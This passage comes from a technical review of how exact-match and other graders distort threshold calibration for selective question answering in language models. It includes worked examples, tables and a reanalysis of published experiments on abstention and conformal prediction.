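Exact match passes almost no wrong answers, so $a$ is close to zero and the formula shrinks to $\tilde r = m + (1-m)r$. Measured risk cannot fall below $m$, however good the answers are. Requiring $\tilde r \leq \varepsilon$ is the same as requiring

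$$r \leq \frac{\varepsilon - m}{1 - m}.$$

If a user allows at most 10% wrong answers and the grader has a 5% miss rate, the system's true risk must be at most 5.3% to meet that limit as graded. The table gives the required true risk for other combinations of limit and miss rate.

| Miss rate | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
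| 10% | impossible | 0% | 11.1% |
| 15% | impossible | impossible | 5.9% |
| 25% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Lee and colleagues write that exact match leads to a "too conservative and vacuous" selection rule. The formula separates these two outcomes. When $m$ is below $\varepsilon$, the rule is conservative and withholds answers it could have given within the target. When $m$ equals $\varepsilon$, only a perfect record passes. When $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, no threshold passes and the rule is vacuous.

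The measured miss rates from the re-grading studies fall on both sides of a 10% target. Exact match missed 7% to 8% of the correct answers from the two best systems on SQuAD, which would turn a 10% target into one of 2% or 3%. On NQ-Open it missed at least 22%, enough to rule out a 20% target as well. (Both figures are averages over all of a system's answers, and the rate among its most confident answers may differ.)

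A method for a different task shows why the limit lies exactly at $m = \varepsilon$. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates a threshold for when to trust a language model that picks the better of two responses. Each correct judgment above the threshold adds $-\varepsilon$ to a running total, each wrong one adds $1-\varepsilon$, and a threshold qualifies if the total is $-1$ or lower. With a 10% target, a correct judgment lowers the total by 0.1 and an error raises it by 0.9, so nine correct judgments offset one error.

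Now suppose that the same budget governs question answering and that exact match supplies the labels. Each rejected paraphrase turns a saving of 0.1 into a cost of 0.9. On average, a truly correct answer contributes

$$m(1-\varepsilon) - (1-m)\varepsilon = m - \varepsilon.$$

At a miss rate of 10% this is zero, so no number of correct answers can offset even one real error.

### Five confidence bands

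Suppose a model answers 1,000 calibration questions. Sorted by confidence, the answers form five bands of 200, with true error rates of 1%, 3%, 8%, 18% and 40%. The target risk is 10%, and the threshold can be set at the bottom of any band. The table shows the risk among answers above each threshold, first with correct labels and then with two constant miss rates.

| Answers above the threshold | True risk | Measured risk, $m$ = 5% | Measured risk, $m$ = 12% |
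|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 600 | 4.0% | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| 800 | 7.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.0% | 18.3% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the system keeps four bands and answers 80% of the questions. At a 5% miss rate, it drops the fourth band, which holds 164 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. At a 12% miss rate, it drops every band, including the top one, in which 198 of 200 answers are right.

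At $m$ = 5%, the developer would measure a risk of 8.8%, just under the target, and would have no reason to suspect that the true risk is 4%.

### What a finite calibration set adds

The example compares measured risk directly with the target, which is not enough to control the risk on new questions, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. The binomial bound requires the measured risk to be below the target by some margin, and rejected correct answers reduce that margin.

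This example uses the same five bands with a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.02. The thresholds are tested in a fixed order, from the most confident band downwards, until one fails, which avoids dividing $\delta$ among the candidates. The table compares the largest number of errors the bound allows with the average number a grader would count.

| Answers above the threshold | Errors allowed | True errors | Errors counted, $m$ = 5% |
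|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| 400 | 27 | 8 | 28 |
| 600 | 44 | 24 | 53 |
| 800 | 62 | 60 | 97 |

With correct labels, four bands still pass, though the fourth is only two errors under the limit. At a 5% miss rate, the average error count exceeds the limit on every row, but by only one error on the first two. Counts vary between calibration sets, so this system would answer 40% of the questions, 20% or none, depending on which set was drawn. When the calibration set is small, a miss rate of half the target can therefore produce a rule under which the system answers nothing.

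More data solves this problem at 5%. With 10,000 calibration questions, the top 6,000 answers would have about 528 counted errors, below the limit of about 550, and three bands would usually pass. No amount of data helps at 12%, because the bound shrinks towards the measured risk, which stays above 12%.

A weaker guarantee, from Badshah and colleagues, also recovers the third band. It holds on average over calibration sets and new questions, whereas the binomial bound protects against an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 questions and a 5% miss rate, the budget total for the top 600 answers averages $-7.2$, so they qualify. At a 12% miss rate, the total is positive for every threshold.

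### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Two experiments from 2026 flipped a random share $\eta$ of the calibration labels, in either direction, and then measured the true risk. Here $m$ and $a$ both equal $\eta$, so the risk measured on the corrupted labels is $\eta + (1-2\eta)r$. It still cannot fall below $\eta$ if fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions with a 10% target. They split 1,172 questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. The results without noise are identical to those the paper reports for one threshold on all the questions, so the experiment appears to use a single threshold. The second column of the table below comes from the formula.

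| Labels flipped | True risk required | Questions answered | True risk observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 83.0% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 56.6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 8.5% | 0.2% |

Coverage falls slowly at first and then steeply, as the formula suggests. At 10% the formula requires a perfect record, yet the system still answered 8.5% of the questions on average. The standard deviation across trials was 17.4 percentage points, about twice the mean, so the likely explanation is that some calibration halves happened to have few flipped labels among their most confident answers.

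*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) splits a model's description of an image into separate claims, deletes those with low scores, and counts it as an abstention if no claim remains. Flipping 5%, 10% and 15% of the claim labels raised abstention from 25% to 54%, 68% and 77%, while the true risk fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%.

Their system kept answering even when 15% of the labels were wrong and the target was 10%, because they average the error rate over all images and count an abstention as zero error. The system can therefore always lower its average by abstaining more. If a system answers a share $c$ of the questions and never makes a mistake, a miss rate of $m$ still gives it a measured average of $cm$, so a target of $\varepsilon$ caps coverage at $\varepsilon/m$. With a miss rate of 25% and a target of 10%, a perfect model could answer at most 40% of the questions,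 whereas under selective risk it would answer none.

Neither test reproduces exact match, because random flips affect every kind of answer equally. Exact match rejects correct answers of particular kinds and almost never accepts a wrong one.

### Miss rates that change with confidence

So far we have assumed that $m$ is the same at every level of confidence. In practice, the correct answers that exact match rejects, such as full sentences and unusual forms of a name, may be concentrated at high or low confidence.

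Suppose first that misses become rarer as confidence rises. A model gives 500 short answers and 500 full sentences, and 95% of each are correct. Exact match misses 2% of the correct short answers and 50% of the correct sentences. The short answers have higher confidence scores, which can happen when the score is the probability of the whole answer (a later section covers the evidence on length). The measured risk is 6.9% for the short answers and 52.5% for the sentences. With a 10% risk target, the threshold accepts all the short answers but only about 36 of the sentences, although both groups are equally reliable.

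A threshold learned this way selects answers that are phrased like the reference. This can also keep the rule from abstaining on every answer. Exact match rejects 26% of the correct answers among all 1,000, and if that rate also held above the threshold, a 10% target would be out of reach. The rate above the threshold is low enough for half of the answers to pass.

Misses can also become more common as confidence rises. This could happen when a reference answer is wrong or outdated and the model gives the right one with high confidence. A confidence score based on whether sampled answers agree in meaning might be high when the model consistently gives the right answer, but always in a full sentence that doesn't match the reference.

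In that case, a stricter threshold may raise the measured risk. For example, suppose 1,000 answers fall into four confidence bands of 250, each with 5 wrong answers, so the true risk is 2% at every threshold. Exact match rejects 37 correct answers in the most confident band, 17 in the next, and 2 in each of the others.

| Answers above the threshold | True risk | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.0% | 16.8% |
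| 500 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 750 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 7.8% |

The system could answer every question and still meet a 10% target for measured risk, but a binary search would miss this. It starts with the 500 most confident answers, where the measured risk is 12.8%, and then moves to a higher threshold, where the risk is even higher. A search that starts from the most confident answers and stops at the first failure ends even sooner. In both cases the developer would conclude that no threshold works.

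The order of the search therefore matters more with exact-match labels than with correct labels. Badshah and colleagues note that a threshold can fail in their method while a more permissive one qualifies, so they take the most permissive threshold that qualifies. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a version of the Geifman and El-Yaniv procedure that computes a bound for each candidate threshold, from high to low confidence. Checking every candidate avoids missing a qualifying threshold that comes after a failing one, but a method that guarantees a small failure probability $\delta$ then has to divide $\delta$ among more tests.

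Lee and colleagues prove that the problem cannot arise if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated, because the selective risk then never rises with the threshold. Perfect calibration means that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Their result concerns correctness judged by true entailment. For exact-match labels, the score would have to be calibrated to the chance of matching the reference. The argument also works under a weaker condition, that the share of answers labelled correct never falls as the score rises. A score can meet this condition for true correctness and still violate it for exact match, as the four bands would if their true error rates fell slightly with confidence.

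### Targets that no threshold can meet

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much any system must abstain to meet a target. Let $\mu$ be the error rate when the model answers everything, and suppose that the confidence score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The system can then give all of its correct answers, a share $1-\mu$ of the total, and add wrong ones until they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of what it gives. Its coverage is $(1-\mu)/(1-\varepsilon)$, so it abstains on

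$$\frac{\mu - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

of the questions. A less perfect score can only increase this share.

For question answering, Kotte counts an answer as an error if it fails exact match. Averaged over five open models, the error rate was 44.1% on TriviaQA and 80.4% on NQ-Open. Meeting a 10% error target therefore requires abstaining on at least 37.9% of TriviaQA questions and 78.2% of NQ-Open questions. In practice, no threshold passed on NQ-Open, even with a 20% target. With a 40% target, 13% of the question-answering configurations (combinations of model, dataset and confidence score) passed.

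Kotte's derivation is sound for any definition of error, but the resulting numbers depend on the grader. For example, if exact match rejected half of the correct answers on NQ-Open, the models' true accuracy would be 39.2% instead of 19.6%, and the minimum abstention would be 56% instead of 78%.

The 78% is also optimistic because reaching it requires a confidence score that ranks answers matching the reference above those that do not. With a constant miss rate of 50%, even a score that ranked true answers perfectly above false ones would have a measured risk of at least 50% at every threshold, so the system would abstain on everything. Kotte attributes part of the abstention beyond the minimum to scores that rank answers badly. Grader misses add to that part, so a developer could spend a long time improving a confidence score that was already good.

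Some thresholds fail because of the score itself. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines a score for whether a question can be answered at all. Right and wrong answers receive similar values, so a threshold on this score hardly lowers the share of wrong ones. The upper bound on that share was 56% and 61% for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and 31% to 47% for those with 7 to 14 billion, so no target below 31% was feasible at any size tested.

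A third cause is too little calibration data. Salem and colleagues point out that 25 examples cannot support a 10% target at $\delta$ = 0.05 even if the model makes no errors. In all three cases, the developer's search finds no threshold. Re-grading a sample of the most confident answers by hand would show whether the grader is the cause.

### Noisy labels in conformal prediction

Most of the theory on faulty calibration labels concerns conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. The user chooses a probability, say 90%, and the method builds sets that contain the true label at least that often. It scores each calibration example by how badly the recorded label fits the model's prediction, then picks a cut-off so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores at or below the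 cut-off. In this literature, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of questions answered.

The 90% guarantee assumes that calibration data and new data come from the same distribution. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) note in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* that corrupted labels break this assumption. In practice, it matters whether the sets then contain the correct answer too often or too rarely.

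Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that label errors usually make the prediction sets larger than necessary. Their main example is CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated with one person's labels, which differed from the majority label on about 5% of the images. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. Random errors give some calibration examples a label that fits badly, which raises the cut-off and lets more labels into every set. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) finds that noisy labels also widen the intervals for numerical predictions and raise their coverage above the target.

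Some label errors lower coverage. In simulations with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, Einbinder and colleagues found that uniformly random errors raised coverage to about 94%, but relabelling the rarest class as the most frequent one lowered it. They consider this kind of error realistic in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. They also prove that for any label noise there is some scoring function with which coverage falls. They still advise that users can rely on conformal prediction without correcting for noise, except in pathological cases. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version of this work.

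Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a formula that covers both directions. For a class $k$ and a cut-off $t$, let $F(t)$ be the share of examples truly in class $k$ whose score for that class is at most $t$, and let $\tilde F(t)$ be the same share among examples that carry the label $k$. The difference

$$\Delta(t) = F(t) - \tilde F(t),$$

averaged over calibration sets and evaluated at the learned cut-off, is the amount by which coverage for that class departs from the target, up to a small term that shrinks with the number of calibration examples.

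Whether coverage is above or below the target depends on which examples are mislabelled. If examples from other classes are labelled $k$, they fit the class badly and have high scores, so $\tilde F$ is lower than $F$ and coverage exceeds the target. Coverage falls below the target if annotators recognise a disease only in its textbook form and label all other cases normal. The examples labelled with the disease then fit it unusually well, so the cut-off is too low and the sets for atypical patients leave the disease out too often.

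These results do not carry over directly to selective risk. One difference is that some cut-off for prediction sets always meets the target, because adding labels never removes the true one and a set of every label must contain it. There may be no abstention threshold that meets the target, because raising the threshold can leave the measured risk among the remaining answers unchanged or increase it, and abstaining on everything leaves no answers whose error rate could meet the target.

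The labels also play different roles. In conformal prediction, a wrong label usually names a class that fits the model's prediction worse, so noise tends to enlarge the prediction sets. In selective prediction, the label marks a single answer right or wrong. Rejecting a correct answer raises the measured risk and accepting a wrong one lowers it, so the direction of the overall effect depends on the rates of both errors. Only scoring errors on answers above the threshold affect this risk, and moving the threshold changes which errors are included.

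The effects differ in size too. Labels that were wrong 5% of the time raised coverage from 90% to 93% in the CIFAR-10H example, but the same rate cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 56.6% in Salem and colleagues' test. The tasks are not comparable in detail, but a 5% error floor takes up half of a 10% risk target, leaving only the other half for selective prediction's real errors.

### The case for erring towards caution

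Researchers who run these tests often regard the extra abstention as an advantage. Salem and colleagues call it "a highly desirable property" and prefer a system that abstains too much to one that confidently answers wrongly. This preference is reasonable when $a$ is zero, because the measured risk is then never below the true risk, so any guarantee about the measured risk also holds for the true risk. A hospital that accepts at most 10% wrong answers and gets 4% is still within its safety limit.

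With false acceptances, the protection depends on the balance between the two error rates. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the highest true risk that can pass:

$$r \leq \frac{\varepsilon - m}{1 - a - m},$$

as long as $m$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and $a + m$ is below 1. This limit stays within the user's target only if

$$a \leq m \cdot \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At a 10% risk target, the true risk stays within the target as long as the false acceptance rate is no more than nine times the miss rate. Exact match easily meets this condition. A judge that rejects 1% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones does not, and would allow a true risk of 11.4%.

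The condition is harder to satisfy when the target is loose. The three graders that Wang and colleagues tested on Natural Questions all missed 20% of the correct answers. If the target risk is 30% and the graders' error rates are the same at every level of confidence, the true risk would be 13% with string matching, 15% with the GPT-3.5 judge, and 36% with BERTScore, which passed 52% of the wrong answers. Atabuzzaman and colleagues say their own method tolerates random label errors, but they warn that a systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive. A grader that most often accepts wrong answers when they are fluent and confident would have such a bias, because its false acceptances would lie above the threshold.

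Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the answers the system gives. In the five-band example, a 5% miss rate prevents 36 wrong answers and withholds 164 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if people ask an expert when the system declines, but if they guess or turn to a less reliable source, they could act on more mistakes. The effect can also be uneven across groups. Salem and colleagues observe that groups who receive more abstentions receive less service, and exact match would cause more abstentions on questions whose answers have many acceptable wordings.

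Salem and colleagues also describe heavy abstention as a failure that people will notice. This is true of a vacuous rule, although the heavy abstention misleadingly suggests that the model is unreliable. A conservative rule doesn't stand out, because its measured risk is just under the target, as it would be with a well-chosen threshold.

Developers may respond to low coverage by raising the target. With a 12% miss rate, the five-band system needs a target of 18.6% to give the 800 answers that correct labels would have allowed at 10%. This works while the grader stays the same, and the true risk is 7.5%. But if they later switch to a grader with no misses and recalibrate without lowering the target, the system will answer all 1,000 questions and get 14% of them wrong.

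## An experiment with exact-match and entailment labels

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of a bad grader more directly than experiments with random label flips, which only imitate one. Using the same models and confidence scores, they learned abstention thresholds from real exact-match labels and from labels people assigned by hand. No threshold learned from the exact-match labels met the target. The experiments date from 2024 and use GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, which are far behind current models, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about systems now in use.

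### Correctness as entailment

Lee and colleagues call a generated answer correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the generated answer is true. Write $\hat y$ for the generated answer and $y$ for the reference. The selective risk they want to control is then

$$P(\hat y \text{ does not entail } y \mid \text{the system answers}).$$

A reply may therefore be more precise than the reference, but a less precise one should fail.

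The paper's own examples are looser than this definition. For a question about when the movie *Benjamin Button* came out, the reference answer is December 25, 2008. Alpaca replied that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" was released in 2008. The paper marks this reply as correct, although the year does not imply the date and the film's title is *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. The Draco Malfoy example also requires knowledge beyond the two texts, because "Tom Felton" entails "Thomas Andrew Felton" only for someone who knows that they are the same man.

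The labels are therefore closer to "a reasonable person would accept this answer" than to strict entailment. That is probably the better standard for most users, but it means the "true" risk in these experiments is the share of answers the labellers rejected. Stricter labellers would have found more errors. The paper does not report how often the labellers agreed with each other.

Where no person has supplied a label, the paper estimates one with an entailment model, which is similarly lenient. Its score is one minus the probability that the reply contradicts the reference, so a reply that is merely compatible with the reference, such as "2008", can score well.

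### The supervised algorithm

The supervised algorithm is the procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv with a different label. Only the error count $k$ changes. For a threshold $\tau$ and confidence scores $c_i$, the two versions count

$$k_{\text{entailment}} = \sum_{i:\,c_i \geq \tau} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \text{ does not entail } y_i], \qquad k_{\text{exact match}} = \sum_{i:\,c_i \geq \tau} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i],$$

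where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

A small difference in the error count can decide whether a threshold passes. The experiments used 3,676 hand-labelled calibration answers from GPT-3.5, a target risk of 25% and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.02. The first candidate threshold accepts the 1,838 most confident answers, and the bound allows about 405 errors among them, or 22%. If 331 of these answers (18%) are wrong, the candidate passes with correct labels. With exact match, it fails if the grader rejects more than about 74 of the 1,507 correct answers, or 5%.

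A person must read each answer to assign an entailment label, while exact match needs only the stored reference. The exact-match version therefore adds unlabelled questions to its calibration set (10,000 in the main comparison), so a shortage of data cannot explain its failure.

### Questions, models and settings

The main experiments use Natural Questions, whose reference answers are short. Lee and colleagues wanted to compare statements with statements, so they used a rule-based program to turn each question and its answer into a sentence and prompted the models to reply in full sentences. They labelled 4,595 replies from GPT-3.5 and 7,374 from Alpaca by hand. They used 80% of each set for calibration and 20% for testing.

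Each model had two confidence scores, answer probability and agreement. An entailment model measured agreement, which is how well other sampled answers supported the chosen one.

A second set of experiments uses SQuAD questions, only GPT-3.5, and a stricter target of 15%. Its reference sentences came from crowdworkers instead of a program, according to Lee and colleagues' published repository.

### Results

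Lee and colleagues split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, using answer probability as the score. The search found a threshold whose bound met the 25% target in all 100 splits when it used human labels, and in none when it used exact match. These counts refer to the bound computed during calibration, not to how many wrong answers the systems gave on the test data.

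The test results come from tables covering both models and both scores. The paper's text cites its table of supervised methods for the comparison with exact match, but that table has no exact-match column. The exact-match figures are in the table of semi-supervised methods, and the rows below combine the two tables. Exact match missed the target in all six settings. The last column is a recalculation, explained after the table.

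| Model, questions and target | Confidence score | Labels | Questions answered | Error rate as reported | Reported rate ÷ share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions, 25% | Probability | Exact match | 55.0% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| | | Human | 64.7% | 17.0% | 26.2% |
| | Agreement | Exact match | 53.3% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| | | Human | 86.0% | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Alpaca, Natural Questions, 25% | Probability | Exact match | 15.8% | 3.6% | 22.7% |
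| | | Human | 17.7% | 4.0% | 22.6% |
| | Agreement | Exact match | 25.6% | 5.5% | 21.4% |
| | | Human | 41.5% | 9.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD, 15% | Probability | Exact match | 47.8% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| | | Human | 89.6% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| | Agreement | Exact match | 48.6% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| | | Human | 31.9% | 4.6% | 14.4% |

Lee and colleagues define the error rate as selective risk, but the numbers they report look more like the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly.

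The human-label rule for Alpaca with answer probability shows why. It answered 17.7% of the questions, with a reported error rate of 4.0%. If 4% of the accepted calibration answers had been wrong, the bound would have been about 6%, far below the 25% target, and the search would have continued to lower thresholds. A halving search with correct labels ends close to the point where accepting another answer would push the bound above the target. With about 1,000 accepted calibration answers, that happens at an error rate of about 21%. If the reported 4.0% is a share of all questions, the error rate among answered questions is 4.0/17.7, or 22.6%, which is close to that level.

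The same division brings all six human-label rows close to their targets, while the reported rates range from 4% to 22%. It would also explain why the observed risk is well below the target, especially for Alpaca. Lee and colleagues note this gap and suggest that they may need a tighter bound. But Alpaca answers fewer questions under its rules, so a rate calculated over all questions would be low for that reason alone. Judging from the published numbers, the recalculated column is probably the selective risk. Two of its human-label figures exceed 25%, but by no more than the sampling error of a test set of about 900 answers.

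The exact-match rule for GPT-3.5 with answer probability answered 55% of the questions with a risk of 13.4% or 24.3%, depending on the reading, and both figures are within the 25% target. However, the search failed to produce a bound certifying to the developer that the risk was within the target. The other three exact-match rules on Natural Questions also met the target.

The target risk on SQuAD was 15%. With one score, the recalculated risk under exact match was 4.5%, which means the rule was much too cautious. With the other score it was 17.1%, which exceeded the target. In both cases, the developer would have seen the same message that no threshold had passed.

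"Vacuous" is therefore fair if it means that the rule has no guarantee at the requested level. "Conservative" fits five of the six settings, where human labels raised coverage by 2 to 42 percentage points. In the sixth, SQuAD with agreement as the score, coverage was 49% with exact-match labels and 32% with human labels, because the exact-match rule used a threshold that would have been rejected with correct labels.

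### What the algorithm does when no threshold passes

Oddly, the system still answers half of its questions after the search fails. The pseudocode for the exact-match version has no separate instruction for failure. The search moves to a higher threshold after each failed candidate and returns the last one it tried. If every candidate fails, the system accepts only its few most confident answers, so coverage should be close to zero.

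The semi-supervised algorithm in the same paper does have such an instruction. It records which candidate had the smallest bound, returns that candidate's threshold and marks the result as a failure. The reported coverage makes sense if the exact-match code works the same way. If exact match rejects nearly every answer at every level of confidence, all the bounds are close to 100%, and the first candidate has the smallest because it has the largest sample. That candidate accepts half of the calibration answers, which is consistent with the coverage of 48% to 55% for the four GPT-3.5 rules.

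The Alpaca results also suggest a fallback. A version of the semi-supervised algorithm that used answer probability failed too, with the same coverage (15.8%) and error rate (3.6%) as the exact-match rule. Two methods with different labels could easily produce the same figures if both had fallen back on the same candidate. The paper does not settle the question, so the 55% is best read as the coverage of a fallback that happened to be reasonable.

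Later methods handle failure more explicitly:

- *LEC* (2025), which accepts any correctness function as its grader, returns a message that no feasible threshold exists.
- Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, also return a message instead of a threshold.
- Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, make the system abstain on every question.

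How much coverage a system loses by using exact match depends heavily on what it does after a failed threshold search. For GPT-3.5 with answer probability, the fallback reduced coverage by about 10 percentage points compared with human labels. A system that abstained on every question instead would have lost all 65 points.

Dong and Shinnou say that when a target is unattainable, the cause is the model and its uncertainty score, and that the calibration procedure is not at fault. The GPT-3.5 experiment is a counterexample to the first claim, because changing the labels while keeping the same model and score raised the number of successful splits from 0 to 100.

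### How much the design contributed

Comparing whole sentences is the strictest form of exact match, because an answer counts as correct only if it has the same wording as the conversion program's output. Sometimes no well-written answer could match. For the film question, the program produced the reference "The movie Benjamin Button come out December 25, 2008", so a model would have to repeat the grammatical mistake to be marked correct.

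Short answers should do better. If the miss rates that Wang, Cheng and colleagues measured for a retrieval system's short answers were the same at every level of confidence, a rule that met a 25% target would have a true risk of 11.8% on Natural Questions and 16.7% on TriviaQA. The learned rule would be conservative, but it could still pass. Short answers from language models are a harder case, since the 55% miss rate on InstructGPT's answers with 64 examples in the prompt would make a 25% target unattainable.

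A third condition could usefully have tested a rule that accepts any sentence containing the original short answer. Such a rule is as easy to apply as exact match, and it would have separated the effect of sentence format from that of wording. It might not have made the threshold usable, though. At the error rates that Wang, Cheng and colleagues' data give for such a rule on Natural Questions, a 25% target would require a true risk below about 7%.

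Lee and colleagues also gave the human labels an advantage by using the same labelling standard for calibration and testing. Had they scored the test answers by exact match, the human-label rules would have looked very unsafe. Their comparison is reasonable if the human labels are closer to the truth, as the examples suggest, but it does not show how the thresholds would perform under independent judges.

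None of this undermines the finding that the label alone can determine whether a search succeeds. But the contrast between 0 and 100 splits was observed with full-sentence references and a 25% target, and it would probably be smaller for a benchmark with short answers and long alias lists.

### Later studies and their graders

The natural follow-up is to calibrate the same threshold method with several graders and compare the results on the same answers. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this experiment. It uses the same binomial bound as Lee and colleagues and searches for the largest share of answers that satisfies it. By default, *COIN* counts an answer to an open-ended question as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference, computed from numerical representations of the two texts, is above 0.7. It also tests two alternatives, entailment in both directions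 and a language-model judge.

The main test of each rule is whether the error rate on new questions stays below the target. This checks the statistics, but it cannot show which grader is best, because the same grader labels both the calibration and the test answers. Comparing graders would require re-grading the accepted answers by hand.

The papers by Dong and Shinnou and by Lin and Dong each use one grader per dataset, so neither isolates the grader's effect. Their results are still informative when compared with the exact-match results.

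Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on TriviaQA, with a similarity cut-off of 0.6. By that measure, the models' error rates before any abstention ranged from 8.8% to 16.9%. With a 10% target and the binomial bound, the search succeeded in all 100 splits for every model, and the systems answered between 52% and almost 100% of the questions. By contrast, Kotte measured an exact-match error rate of 44.1% on the same benchmark, which limits coverage to 62% at that target even with a perfect confidence score.

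The two papers used different models and possibly different prompts, but much of the gap is probably due to the similarity grader accepting wrong answers. Vicuna-7B, one of Dong and Shinnou's weaker models, had an error rate of 41.0% on CommonsenseQA, whose multiple-choice questions can be graded reliably by checking the chosen option. On TriviaQA, where it had to write its own answers, its measured error rate was only 16.9%. Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, scored 83.7% on TriviaQA, higher than the 81.5% that human graders gave the retrieval system in Wang, Cheng and colleagues' study. Text similarity tends to be high when a wrong answer has the same form as the right one, such as another year or another person's name in the same sentence.

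If half of the wrong answers passed the similarity test and no correct ones failed, a measured risk of 10% would be a true risk of 20%. The systems would answer many more questions than under exact match, but their certificates would be weaker guarantees of correctness. The similarity cut-off is also a convention. The two papers use 0.6 and 0.7 on the same benchmark, and a lower cut-off makes every target easier to meet.

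When the target is strict, the choice of bound can matter as much as the choice of grader. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou's search with Hoeffding's inequality failed in all 100 splits for six of the seven models. With the exact binomial bound and the same labels, it never failed for three of those six models, and it failed in 4, 34 and 99 splits for the other three. A developer whose search fails under a loose bound should try a tighter one before attributing the failure to the model or the labels.

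Lin and Dong's experiments show roughly how much the calibration method matters when the labels stay fixed. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, they counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap F1 with any reference was at least 0.5. With a 15% target and Llama-3.1-8B, coverage ranged from 30.1% under Hoeffding's inequality to 45.8% under the method from *LEC*, which controls risk only on average over calibration sets. Their own method had 42.6% coverage. These differences, up to 16 percentage points, are about as large as several of the gaps between exact-match and human labels in Lee and colleagues' table.

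Lin and Dong also found failures that were not caused by paraphrase. MedMCQA is a set of medical multiple-choice questions, so a correct answer cannot be marked wrong for its wording when answers are scored by the option chosen. Their method still found no threshold in 22% of the MedMCQA splits at a 5% target. On CoQA the figure was 16%. With a 15% target, failures on CoQA fell from 8% of the splits with 100 calibration examples to none with 1,000.

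Code has the same problem as free text, since two correct programs are rarely identical character for character. But code can be run, so *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation* replaces text comparison with automatically generated unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right outputs. The selective generator abstains when it is uncertain, and programs that fail the tests count toward its error rate. This removes the penalty for unusual but correct code, though a faulty program can still pass if no test triggers the fault.

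## Comparisons of confidence scores under different graders

Lee and colleagues changed the labels and kept the confidence scores fixed. Developers also have to choose a confidence score, usually with benchmarks that test how well each one separates correct answers from wrong ones. The grader determines which answers count as correct, so a poor grader can make a worse score look best and reduce coverage before calibration begins.

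### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Most benchmarks rank confidence scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to every score would leave it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. An abstention threshold also depends only on the order, so AUROC is a natural first test.

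AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, while results at a strict threshold depend mostly on the answers with the highest confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 120 of them correct, and two confidence scores each divide the answers into a high and a low group.

| | Correct answers scored high | Wrong answers scored high | AUROC | Risk in the high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 72 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 0.75 | 10% |
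| Score B | 108 of 120 | 32 of 80 | 0.75 | 23% |

With a 10% target, and ignoring sampling error, score A lets the system answer 40% of the questions and score B none. With a 25% target, A still allows 40% but B allows 70%. The risk-coverage curve shows this difference because it plots the risk at every level of coverage. Some papers summarise a similar curve in one number. For example, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports the area under a curve of accuracy as the system rejects more of its least confident answers. These summaries depend on correctness labels, as AUROC does.

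### The main confidence scores

Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer:

$$p(\hat y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(\hat y_i \mid \hat y_{<i}, x),$$

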